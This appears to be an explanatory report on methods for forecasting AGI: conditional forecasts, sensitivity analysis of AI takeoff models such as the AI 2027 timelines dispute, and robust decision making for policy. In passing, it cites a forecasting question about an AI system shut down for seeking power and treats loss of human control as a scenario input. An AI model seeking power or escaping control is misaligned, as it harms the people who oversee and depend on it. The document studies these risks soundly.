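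A forecast conditional on AGI needs a test for AGI, a deadline and someone to judge the result. Analysts also have to use the same definition of AGI for P(AGI) and P(Y given AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* helps here because its survey asked separately about the dates of AGI and of the "rapid" scenario.

Even a clearly worded conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition never comes true. Prediction markets then have to refund the bets, and nobody learns whether the forecasters understood what would follow AGI.

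### Conditional forecasts and causal effects

P(Y given AGI) is the probability of Y in worlds where AGI arrives. Those worlds may differ from the others in many ways that AGI did not cause.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of an arms race between major powers. If there is a race, the chance of AGI by 2040 is 80% and the chance of war is 30%. If there is no race, those chances are 20% and 10%. Suppose also that AGI itself has no effect on war. The chance of war is then 26% if AGI arrives by 2040 and 14% if it doesn't, because the chance that there was a race is 80% in the first case and 20% in the second. The 12-point gap comes from the arms race, so a reader who took it as the effect of AGI would be wrong even though every forecast was correct.

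The economic survey has the same problem. The economists' median forecasts of labor force participation in 2050 are 59.2% if AI progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid. Karger and colleagues use the gap to estimate that AI would eliminate about 10 million jobs, but they add in a footnote that the two scenarios probably differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate AI's effect. Even the part of the gap that AI causes might include people who choose to stop working, because some respondents thought rapid progress would make a universal basic income inevitable, and the median economist expected such a policy to lower participation by two percentage points.

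A warning sign can be useful without causing the outcome it predicts, just as a falling barometer doesn't cause the storm. McCaslin and colleagues deliberately allowed questions whose links to extinction weren't causal. One asked whether developers would have to shut down an expensive AI system because it had started seeking power. Superforecasters said a yes would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 2.4 on average. This doesn't imply that developers should leave such a system running, since the estimate would rise because of what the shutdown revealed about AI, even if the shutdown itself did nothing to increase the risk.

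When analysts do want a causal effect, they can compare worlds with the same background. In the arms race example, the chance of war is 30% with a race and 10% without one, whether or not there is AGI, so AGI's apparent effect disappears. This method accounts only for background factors that somebody has thought of. A government could test many policies by choosing at random where to try them first and measuring the difference, but nobody can randomly assign whether the world gets AGI.

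Forecasters can also estimate the effect of changing one thing while holding the rest fixed. Karger and colleagues asked for the effects of six policies "in isolation", ignoring the circumstances in which a government might adopt them. Otherwise, people might have confused the effects of a job guarantee with those of the recession that led to it. The economists expected retraining grants for displaced workers to add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth by 2030 and half a percentage point to labor force participation.

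The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, on the LEAP wave of May and June 2026, describes its forecasts for different AI scenarios as a way to "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress. That wording is suitably careful, because comparing the scenarios can't fully identify the extra risk without an assumption about how else they differ.

### Answers that contradict one another

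People often give conditional forecasts that are inconsistent with their other forecasts. If P(AGI) is 0.5 and P(Y given AGI) is 0.6, then P(Y) must be at least 0.3, even if Y never happens without AGI. Someone who answers 0.2 has made the same mistake as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters. Even superforecasters often made it at first in the conditional trees study, so the survey included a check for it and a prompt to revise.

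Ranges can conflict too. An economist might give rapid progress a substantial probability and a very wide range for growth if it happens, but a narrow range for growth overall. Between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, implied a negative variance for the slower scenarios, which is impossible. Some of these conflicts may come from the curves that Karger and colleagues fitted to the answers. They excluded these answers from their analysis of disagreement, which is reasonable but may have removed some of the economists who were least sure what rapid progress would bring.

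It is better to ask only about the branches and calculate the total. For their final tree, McCaslin and colleagues gave superforecasters all 16 combinations of four events. The probabilities of the combinations had to add up to 100%, and respondents could see the overall chance of extinction their answers implied. If that total seemed wrong, they knew they needed to reconsider at least one branch.

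Software may eventually do much of this work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought the systems still trailed the best superforecasters on such questions but expected them to improve gradually.

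### Conditioning on what people do

The forecasts above mostly depend on what AI can do, which few of their readers control. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts partly because forecasts seldom show how a decision would change the outcome. An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask instead how AI timelines and capabilities would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

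This argument is most persuasive for governments and companies that can influence AI development. A small country's finance ministry can't, so it can use a plain probability of AGI much as people use a rain forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella. But it still needs to know how well each of its policies would work in each branch.

Suppose the ministry can either keep its tax on wages or switch to a broader tax that also covers profits. With the wage tax, the pension fund has a 60% chance of running short if AGI arrives by 2040 and a 10% chance if it doesn't. With the broader tax, the chances are 30% and 15%. If p is the probability of AGI by 2040, the overall chance of a shortfall is 0.10 + 0.50p with the wage tax and 0.15 + 0.15p with the broader one. The broader tax is safer whenever p is above about 14%. An official who puts p at 30% and another who puts it at 80% can therefore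 agree on the broader tax without settling their disagreement about AGI.

The four percentages have to describe what would happen if this ministry chose each tax. A forecaster who instead pictures the kind of government that switches to a broader tax may think of one whose wage revenue has already collapsed, and will then overestimate the broader tax's risk.

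## Sensitivity analysis when the model itself may be wrong

For the finance ministry, the broader tax was the safer choice if the chance of AGI by 2040 was above about 14%. If its analysts estimate that chance with a model of AI progress, they need to know how much the estimate depends on assumptions the model's builders could easily have made differently, which is what sensitivity analysis measures. Most standard methods vary a model's numbers but not its equations, a serious drawback when people disagree about the equations.

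### One input at a time, or all of them together

The simplest method changes one input and holds the rest at their best estimates. Suppose AI can do software tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes, and analysts want to know when it will manage tasks long enough to automate programming. They estimate that the task length must double ten times and that each doubling will take six months, for a total of 60 months. But the number of doublings needed might be as low as five (tasks of eight hours) or as high as 15 (about four working years), and each doubling could take four to eight months. Changing only the number of doublings gives a total of 30 to 90 months, while changing only the time per doubling gives 40 to 80.

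Both ranges are too narrow, because the analysts could be wrong about both inputs at once. The full range runs from 20 months, for five fast doublings, to 120 months, for 15 slow ones. Modellers therefore usually vary all the inputs together. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each input, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times.

The simulation shows how widely the results spread but not which input is responsible. Sobol indices, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol devised, divide the variance of the output among the inputs. For an output Y and an input X, the first-order index is

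S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

To calculate the numerator, analysts fix X at one value and average Y over all the other inputs. They repeat this for every other value of X, then take the variance of those averages. The index is the share of the variance in Y that would disappear, on average, if they knew the true value of X.

In the example, suppose the low and high values are equally likely and the two inputs are independent. The four possible results are 20, 40, 60 and 120 months, which have a variance of 1,400. The averages are 30 months with five doublings and 90 with 15, and their variance is 900. The number of doublings therefore has an index of 900/1,400, or 64%. The index for their speed is 29%. The remaining 7% comes from an interaction, since slow doublings cause more delay when there are more of them. Analysts with time to research only one input should study how long the tasks need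 to be.

Testing one input at a time can make two inputs seem unimportant when changing both would transform the result. Sandberg describes a growth model in which new technology depends on existing technology raised to a power θ and on capital raised to a power β. Output becomes infinite in a finite time if θ + β is greater than 1. If θ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, raising either by 0.08 keeps the sum below 1, but raising both brings it to 1.06, and output becomes infinite in a finite time.

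### Progress that feeds on itself

AI that helps to build better AI is the most important case of this kind. A simple equation for it is

dA/dt = A^(1+e)

where A is AI capability, which starts at 1, and e is the strength of the feedback. If e is 0, capability grows at a constant rate. If e is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If e is negative, research gets harder faster than AI can speed it up. The solution is A = (1 − et)^(−1/e), or ordinary exponential growth when e is 0.

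| e | A at time 1 | A at time 5 | A at time 9 | Time when A reaches 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.6 | 58 | 610 | 10.0 |
| 0 | 2.7 | 150 | 8,100 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 1,000 | Ten billion | 5.0 |

At time 1, the fastest case is only about 11% ahead of the slowest, a gap that errors in measuring AI capability could easily hide. By time 9, it is ahead by a factor of 16 million. Early data therefore barely separate futures that later differ enormously. Genewein and colleagues warn that under this kind of growth, uncertainty widens so quickly that a mean or median forecast may give decision-makers very little information.

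In the last column, the same uncertainty about e that changes capability at time 9 by a factor of millions changes the date of a given capability by only a factor of two. So forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone can look fairly robust even though forecasts of the world in a particular year, such as the ministry's forecast of pay in 2050, do not.

When e is 0.1, A becomes infinite at time 10. No real quantity can do that, so the equation must stop applying before then because of something it leaves out, such as a shortage of chips or electricity. The equation doesn't show how large A will be at that point. If e could be as high as 0.12, A might already be infinite by time 9. Its variance would then not be finite, so Sobol indices, which divide up that variance, could not be calculated.

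Sandberg discusses economists who rule out every value of e except 0. A positive e implies infinite knowledge in the future, and a negative e implies that knowledge started from nothing at a definite past date, here time −10. Sandberg objects that a simplified model need not hold for all time. That seems right, because an equation with e = 0.1 could describe the next few years well and still fail later.

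Estimating e means measuring the returns to AI research. Davidson and Houlden, in work for the research organisation Forethought, use a measure called r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, the effort at any moment is proportional to A. Cumulative effort R then grows at the rate A, while A equals R^r. Together, these give the feedback equation with e = 1 − 1/r, apart from a constant that only changes the unit of time. The three cases in the table correspond to r values of 0.91, 1 and 1.11.

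To tell them apart, researchers would have to know r to within about 10%, and they are far from that precision. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result threefold a year and another that they cut it sixfold. These rates amount to 1.6 and 2.6 doublings of efficiency a year. For the same research effort, the higher estimate makes r about 60% larger, enough to turn an r of 0.8 into 1.3.

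### Davidson's takeoff model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes an earlier model by Davidson, one of the most influential models of how AI might automate its own development. Davidson divided AI research into many tasks and used the human brain to estimate how much effective computing power it would take to train an AI that could do all of them. Another input was how much less it would take to automate the first 20%. In the model, research speeds up as AI does more of the tasks, so AI can do the rest sooner.

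With Davidson's original inputs, the model gave a date of about 2040 for AGI. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than those inputs assumed, and AI Futures Project reports that updated inputs give dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The equations did not change, so an ordinary sensitivity analysis can show the risk of this kind of error if its input ranges are wide enough.

### The dispute over the AI 2027 timelines model

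In *Timelines Forecast*, which provided the modelling behind the dates in *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would have a superhuman coder. They defined this as a system that does programming tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer and is cheap enough to run 30 copies for every engineer. In their simpler method, they started from AI that succeeds 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks and estimated when it would manage much longer ones. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would have to manage tasks that take ten years, whereas Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Each gave a probability of 40% or more to a curve in which task length first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

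The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal criticized this curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025). The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so even infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/0.1, or 45, months. The curve therefore becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts. When a Reddit user cut the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

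The same property makes the two forecasters' disagreement look small. Lifland's required task length, ten years of work, is more than 80 times Jurkovic's six weeks. If every doubling took 4.5 months, their dates would be about 29 months apart, but on the accelerating curve the gap is only about eight. A sensitivity analysis using that curve would show that the required task length hardly matters, but only because of the choice of curve.

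AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting point should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable AI already is. By that rule, AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would need about 16 years for its next doubling. This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, which lowered the starting point without lengthening the first doubling.

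However, it does not justify the 10% figure. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months. At 20%, it would do so in less than 23 months. The original model gave no range for this number. Lifland later estimated it from intuition about how much harder longer tasks are. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, but comparing weeks with years implied 30%.

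Past data can't settle the matter either. When titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, they matched the data about equally well. By 2030, one reaches an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. To show how little the data rule out, titotal also drew six curves that could each be said to fit them, without endorsing any. These curves put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique, and said it relied more on conceptual arguments. The main one is that AI better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite time horizon, so growth must speed up at some point for such AI to ever exist. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that growth has already begun to speed up.

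Lifland and Jurkovic's preferred method begins with the research test RE-Bench, where they needed AI to score 1.5. They assumed that scores would level off at around 2.0 and reported that moving this ceiling by 0.25 changed the date by only about half a year. But titotal pointed out that every ceiling they tried was above 1.5, so AI was certain to get there. With a ceiling of 1.4, it never would. The result looked stable because the range stopped short of the values that would have changed it. (The forecasters in any case typed their own dates into the simulation instead of using the fitted curve.)

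The most useful test was to run the model backwards. By titotal's calculation, it implied that AI research in 2025 was already about two-thirds faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. AI Futures Project traced the mismatch to a bug, and fixing it delayed the median date by nine months. The team also made a few small corrections of its own, besides those prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Together, these changes moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

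When outsiders' checks can nearly halve a probability, planners should not rely on its exact value. Still, AI Futures Project is right that a 30% chance is plenty to plan for. It also argues that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

The forecasting company FutureSearch, which had co-written *Timelines Forecast*, used the same preferred method and got a much later date. Schwarz, in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, gives its median as January 2032, compared with December 2028 for Lifland. The two sides roughly agreed about RE-Bench. They disagreed about the steps from there to real programming:

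| Remaining step | FutureSearch | Lifland and Jurkovic's average |
|---|---|---|
| Working on very large bodies of code | 11 months | 3 months |
| Working without tests or other outside feedback | 18.3 months | 4.5 months |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 13.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Unforeseen difficulties | 14.7 months | 4.3 months |

Feedback is the largest difference. Developers train AI largely on work that people or software can check, and Schwarz doubts that they can quickly collect such training data for projects that take people six months. Nobody had measured any of these gaps, so the inputs that moved the date most had the least evidence.

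### The AI Futures Model and its updates

In December 2025 AI Futures Project replaced the disputed model. With all of Lifland's inputs at their medians, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. New estimates of the inputs, including slower growth in computing power and staff, accounted for about two of the five years. Changes to the equations and code accounted for about three. Two of those came from giving AI less credit for speeding up research before it can fully automate coding, partly because the old equations had ignored how research gets harder. The third came from including the computing power that experiments need.

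The shape of the time-horizon curve still matters a great deal. With the inputs of Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the team, the model gives 2029 for full automation of coding. If the time horizon grows exponentially rather than superexponentially, the date becomes 2034. If it also doubles every four months, as it recently had, the date is 2030. The effect of the curve's shape depends on the doubling time, so testing either by itself would be misleading.

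What happens after that depends mainly on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The old model assumed that each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, with improvements in taste alone, each takes 20% longer. In terms of the feedback equation, e fell from about 0.5 to about −0.26. AI Futures Project attributes most of the change to a new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, which it based on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. Even so, doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the old model. (More computing power can also speed up progress in the full model.)

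The forecasts then moved earlier again, with Kokotajlo's median for automated coding going from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that using time horizons to set the date had "huge weaknesses", including disagreement about the shape of the curve. They added two alternatives, one extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and the other extrapolating revenue. Their dates changed only slightly.

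In November, one uncertain new measurement changed the forecasters' dates more than two new methods had. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all think that AI able to replace every human AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

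### Mechanisms that the model leaves out

However many inputs analysts vary, they explore only what the model contains. Lifland's update to the disputed model in May 2025 included changes of both kinds. For the time-horizon method, they had these effects on the median:

| Change | Kind of change | Effect on the median date |
|---|---|---|
| Research gets harder as it advances | Equation | 13 months later |
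| Acceleration can begin partway through | Equation | 5 months later |
| A range for software's share of AI progress | Input | 3 months later |
| A range for how quickly doublings shorten | Input | 1 month later |
| A larger starting share for software | Input | 1 month earlier |

The biggest effect, 13 months, came from a mechanism that the original model lacked. The team had unknowingly assumed that software progress does not get harder, so varying the original inputs could not have revealed this effect. The one-month effects are too small to distinguish from noise in the simulations. They are also a poor measure of how much those inputs matter, because giving an input a range can make the forecast much less certain without moving its median. After all the May changes, the median was 18 months later, but the upper end of the 80% range had moved from 2039 to 2052.

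A missing mechanism can also change which inputs seem important. Suppose a shortage of chips stops A in the feedback equation from growing past a limit between 500 and 2,000. By time 12, all three cases in the earlier table have hit the limit, so e has a Sobol index of zero and the limit accounts for all the variance. In a model that left out the limit, e would have seemed to be the only input worth studying.

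Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025), in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, list mechanisms that they think the project underestimated or left out. Some experiments take weeks or months however clever the researcher is. Companies may prioritize consumer products over automating their own research. Governments may also intervene, which Schwarz and colleagues think could matter most. All the simulations in *Timelines Forecast* assume no government slowdown, so their shared result that a superhuman coder could arrive soon is not evidence that governments would allow it.

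### Testing the equations as well as the inputs

Analysts can remove each mechanism in turn and see what changes. When titotal took AI's acceleration of research out of Lifland's preferred model, the median date moved about four years later, but the most likely date hardly changed, so looking only at the peak of the distribution would have missed the effect. If a model has several kinds of feedback, analysts should also run it with all of them removed, because the remaining ones can hide the effect of removing just one. Lifland did this for both sources of acceleration in the May update. The method can test only mechanisms already in the model, but it takes little effort and shows which ones need the strongest evidence.

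Comparing models of different form can reveal what a single model lacks. In December 2025, AI Futures Project compared its model with a very crude alternative, extrapolating the revenue of leading AI companies. That revenue was then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, which would bring it to $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. *GATE*, which estimates computing needs in much the same way as Davidson's model, gives 2034 for AGI with its median inputs. These dates are close to those of the AI Futures Model, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. Davidson's work inspired many of the choices in the AI 2027 models, and all of these methods assume that recent trends will continue. A comparison is more informative if it includes a model that could give a very different answer, such as titotal's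 curve in which the time horizon levels off at ten hours. METR has since measured horizons of up to 27 hours, so that version has failed, but a higher ceiling is still possible.

Analysts can also widen their ranges according to how wrong similar models have been. Corrections to the AI 2027 model roughly doubled the time from its publication to its median date, from 28 months to 55. Corrections to Davidson's 2023 model cut the time to AGI by more than half, from about 17 years to about seven. If errors of this size are typical, a model that puts AGI ten years away is compatible with anything from about five years to twenty. Two cases are far too few to establish what is typical, and both measure error against a later version of the same model, because the predicted events have not happened.

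Past forecasting errors are a better guide to the size of the next error than to its direction. In December 2025 Lifland moved the new model's median for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because the previous model's forecasts had been too early. Eleven months later, Lifland expected the harder milestone of automated research in 2027. Kokotajlo had kept the median unchanged and given more probability to both very early and very late dates, which is safer when nobody knows whether the model's dates are too early or too late.

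Sarma and colleagues want organisations with no stake in the results to test influential AI forecasting models routinely, as happens with models in climate science and economics. They recommend challenging the core assumptions, publishing sensitivity analyses, and comparing predictions with outcomes. Johnson and titotal did much of this work for the AI 2027 model, titotal in spare time, and the AI Futures Project paid them $500 each.

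## Choosing policies without a probability for each future

Corrections to one forecasting model nearly halved its estimate of the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. A finance ministry that had built its tax plans around the first figure would have had to redo them. It could instead look for a plan that works tolerably well whichever figure is right. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed this idea at RAND into a method called robust decision making, which they describe in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They call a policy robust if it does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures and by the standards of people who want different things.

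### A regret table

Suppose the ministry is comparing three policies. Policy A spends tax revenue as it comes in, B saves some of it, and C builds a large reserve and taxes profits as well as wages. The payoffs below are invented. The figures in brackets are regrets, meaning how far each policy's payoff falls short of the best payoff in that future.

| Policy | Slow AI progress | Steady | Explosive | Largest regret |
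|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (0) | 2 (4) | −20 (24) | 24 |
| B | 8 (2) | 6 (0) | −5 (9) | 9 |
| C | 3 (7) | 5 (1) | 4 (0) | 7 |

If progress is slow, the best available payoff is 10 and C's payoff is 3, so C's regret is 7. This is C's largest regret in any future, and it is smaller than the largest regret for B (9) or A (24). An official who wants to minimise the largest regret therefore picks C, without using any probabilities.

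An official who gives the three futures probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 picks B, which has an expected payoff of 6.1, compared with 4.6 for A and 3.7 for C. It is quicker for the two officials to work out how high the probability of explosive progress would have to be to change this choice than to agree on whether 0.1 is right.

Let p be the probability of explosive progress, and keep slow progress twice as likely as steady progress. Without explosive progress, B averages 7.3 and C averages 3.7, so B leads by about 3.7. With explosive progress, C leads by 9. C is therefore the better choice when 9p > 3.7(1 − p), or when p is above about 29%. (A never comes out ahead, because it only matches B's average without explosive progress and does far worse with it.) Officials only need to agree on whether p is above or below this threshold, so one who puts it at 5% and another who puts it at 20%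 can both choose B.

The threshold still depends on the 2-to-1 ratio. C would overtake B at 10% if steady progress were the only alternative to explosive progress, and at 36% if slow progress were the only alternative. The official's estimate of 20% lies between these figures, so the official should check the ratio before choosing between B and C.

### The steps of robust decision making

Anyone can do this by hand for three policies and three futures. Robust decision making extends it to problems with dozens of uncertain inputs, where a computer may have to simulate thousands of futures.

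| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Frame the problem | Data, existing models and the views of the people affected | Lists of policies, uncertainties and measures of success, and the possible relationships among them |
| Run the policies | Those lists | Each policy's result and regret in each future |
| Look for failures | The results for the most promising policy | A short description of the conditions in which it fails |
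| Revise and repeat | Those conditions, and people's ideas for coping with them | A better policy, ready for the same tests and some new ones |
| Judge the remaining risk | The failures that nobody managed to remove | How likely they would have to be to justify a different policy |

Scenario discovery is the search for the conditions under which a policy fails. For AI governance, *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* recommends a tool called the Patient Rule Induction Method. The computer starts with the full range of every input and trims off one thin slice at a time, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining futures. Suppose policy B fails in 100 of 1,000 futures. The trimming might end with "explosive progress, and AI does over half of cognitive work", a description that fits 90 futures, including 80 of the failures. That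 description would cover 80% of all failures, and 89% of the futures matching it would be failures. A narrower description might match a higher share of failures but would miss more of them overall.

The ministry's analysts wrote their earlier scenarios before testing any policy. In scenario discovery, analysts test a policy first and build the scenario from the results, so it contains only the details that affect how the policy performs.

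### How the first full trial went

Lempert and colleagues tried the method on a century of economic growth and pollution. They used a small model of a rich North and a poor South, with 43 uncertain inputs. The more detailed models available could not produce a wide enough range of futures. The policies sped up the fall in pollution per dollar of output. The study judged them by four measures of success, which differed in whether they covered the South and whether they counted the environment.

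A slight speed-up did well in three well-known scenarios for the century, but small changes to the assumptions behind one of them could make it fail catastrophically. No fixed speed-up was robust, because modest ones failed when the environment was fragile and aggressive ones wasted money when it wasn't.

The team then tried a pollution target that governments had to meet whatever the cost. It looked robust until a computer search from 500 random starting points found a future in which cutting the South's pollution cost about ten times as much as in the past, and meeting the target ruined the South's economy. So the team added a "safety valve" that let governments relax the target if meeting it cost more than 1% of GDP.

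The revised policy had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 futures. In those 51, the best alternative on average was a laxer target that governments had to meet at any cost. Lempert and colleagues calculated that switching to that alternative would be worthwhile only if each of the 51 futures was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. At exactly ten times, the 51 would have a combined probability of 510/(510 + 2,227), or about 19%.

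They also asked RAND experts what surprises might defeat the policy. The experts suggested a leap in technology, a global epidemic, and a generation that lives in virtual worlds and cares about nothing familiar to us. Allowing for the leap in technology made the policy only slightly easier to reject. The ratio fell to five from nearly ten, which corresponds to a combined probability of about 12%.

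Conventional decision analysts collect probabilities first and then calculate the best policy. Lempert and colleagues say their approach is consistent with the usual theory of probability but reverses the usual practice. They design the policies first, which leaves people with only one or two probabilities to judge. The trial is good evidence that this can be done, but it is not a reason to adopt a safety valve, because the model was crude and RAND staff stood in for the people the policy would affect.

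### Few applications to AI

Planners have since used such methods for water supplies and transport, but work on AI policy consists almost entirely of proposals. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* calls for a model that generates tens of thousands of futures for think tanks to test their plans against, and its author knows of nobody doing this for AI governance. *Rebooting AI Governance* sketches two simulations of governments, companies and users interacting, one about fairness and one about existential risk, but reports no results.

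*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends robust decision making for choosing which emergency capabilities a government should pay for. Preparing for a broad set of AI scenarios would require far more capabilities than any government could afford. The paper would give priority to capabilities that are valuable in many futures and to cheap protection against the worst ones. These criteria are sensible, but nobody has yet tested a list of capabilities against the futures to see which ones meet them.

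RAND's own recent work on AGI makes a qualitative case for robustness. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes, and on keeping its options open, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Sarma and colleagues list investments that they expect to be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems. They contrast these with policies that make sense on only one timeline, such as strict safety rules in the near term. The classification is plausible, but a simulation might have revealed futures in which the investments they consider robust fail.

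Crisis exercises test responses in one future at a time. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants, all about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Such exercises can expose gaps in a plan for that crisis, but they can't test how the plan would work in a different one.

Simulations may be lacking partly because they are hard to build. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* illustrates the method with the board game Othello, in which a computer could test a strategy on billions of games and find that it does badly in the endgame. Analysts know the rules of Othello but not those of a world with ASI. They could still include "people keep control of the leading systems" as an input that is either true or false, and use their own judgement to set the payoffs when it is false. The runs would then show whether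 the choice of policy depends on that judgement, but not how an ASI would behave.

### Signposts and triggers

The policies that do best in many futures are often adaptive, like the target with a safety valve. An adaptive plan needs signposts, which are the developments people monitor, and triggers, which are the values at which they change the policy. A company that launches a product in a test market uses sales as a signpost, and a certain sales figure might be the trigger for selling nationwide.

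The two triggers that Sarma and colleagues suggest are AI completing multiweek software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. METR's time horizons could serve as a rough signpost for the first. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it will reach 80 hours, or two weeks of work, around May 2027. (A model at that point would still fail half the time, so a reliable system would come later.)

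A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose the ministry needs three years to pass a new tax and set up its collection, and wants to finish before AI can do projects that take a skilled person a year, or about 2,000 hours. It chooses as its trigger the point when AI can do two-week projects, or 80 hours of work. The length of project AI can do would then have to double about 4.6 times to reach 2,000 hours. At seven months per doubling, the pace Sarma and colleagues give for the period since 2019, the ministry would have 32 months, nearly enough. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would have only 17.

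To get three years' warning at the faster pace, the ministry would have needed a trigger at about two hours, ten doublings before the 2,000-hour mark. Leading models had already reached 12 hours by February 2026. The ministry may have longer than this suggests, because employers take time to adopt what AI can do, but it can't count on the trigger to give three years' warning.

Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, watching and updating may be unrealistic, and governments may have to make their most important decisions before they have the evidence. They would base the timing of help for workers on observed job losses, but they want governments to build the means of providing it beforehand, since unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislative and administrative work.

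Secrecy shortens the warning further. Only AI companies can measure how much of their research is automated, and *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* notes that when everyone has a reason to keep information secret, a signpost may become visible only when it is already time to react. An earlier trigger gives more time but also more false alarms. The ministry could limit the harm from false alarms by using early triggers only for low-stakes steps, such as drafting the tax law, and leaving high-stakes ones, such as collecting the tax, for later.

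It is less clear whether a trigger should start a response automatically. Sarma and colleagues advise against such "trip wires". AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think officials cannot specify the right threshold or the right response far enough ahead. Their point about responses is fair, but the lack of reaction to past milestones also shows how easily governments ignore them when they have agreed on nothing beforehand. A trigger that required officials to review the plan within a month would commit them to making a decision without fixing in advance what they decide.

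### Objections and replies

The result can depend on which futures the ministry includes. If it leaves out explosive progress, the largest regrets for A, B and C become 4, 2 and 7, and B replaces C as the choice. B also replaces C if the ministry keeps all three futures and adds one in which C drives companies abroad and loses 10 while A and B break even. C's largest regret is then 10, and B's is still 9. Adding a policy that nobody wants can also change the choice. If the ministry adds a reckless policy D with payoffs of 13, 0 and −30, C's regret under slow progress rises to 10, and B again replaces C.

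Lempert and colleagues reply that analysts should include too many futures rather than too few. People can examine an implausible future and remove it if it affects the choice, but they may never notice a missing one. Inviting critics to look for futures in which the policy fails also helps, but critics can suggest only what they can imagine. If many think tanks tested their plans on the same model, they would all miss whatever it leaves out, and their plans could all fail together.

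Including more futures makes it easier for an extreme one to dominate the choice of policy. Lempert and colleagues concede that the rule of minimising the largest regret can be too sensitive to improbable disasters. The statistician L. J. Savage, whose work they draw on, described it as a rule of thumb for people who are vague about probabilities but certain that some policy's largest loss would be acceptably small. Nobody can be certain that the largest loss would be small if the futures include human extinction.

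Regret does filter out disasters that no policy can affect. If every policy scores −100 in some future, they all have zero regret there, so that future doesn't influence the choice. Lempert and colleagues also look for policies with small regret in most futures, instead of applying Savage's rule mechanically. They then ask how likely the exceptions would have to be to justify choosing a different policy. This question is useful because, as Sarma and colleagues warn, people can defend almost any spending on precautions by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

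But this approach becomes less useful as the stakes rise. If the ministry's loss from explosive progress under policy B were 1,000 instead of 5, the threshold for switching to C would fall from 29% to less than 0.4%. Few people could say confidently whether the true probability was above or below that.

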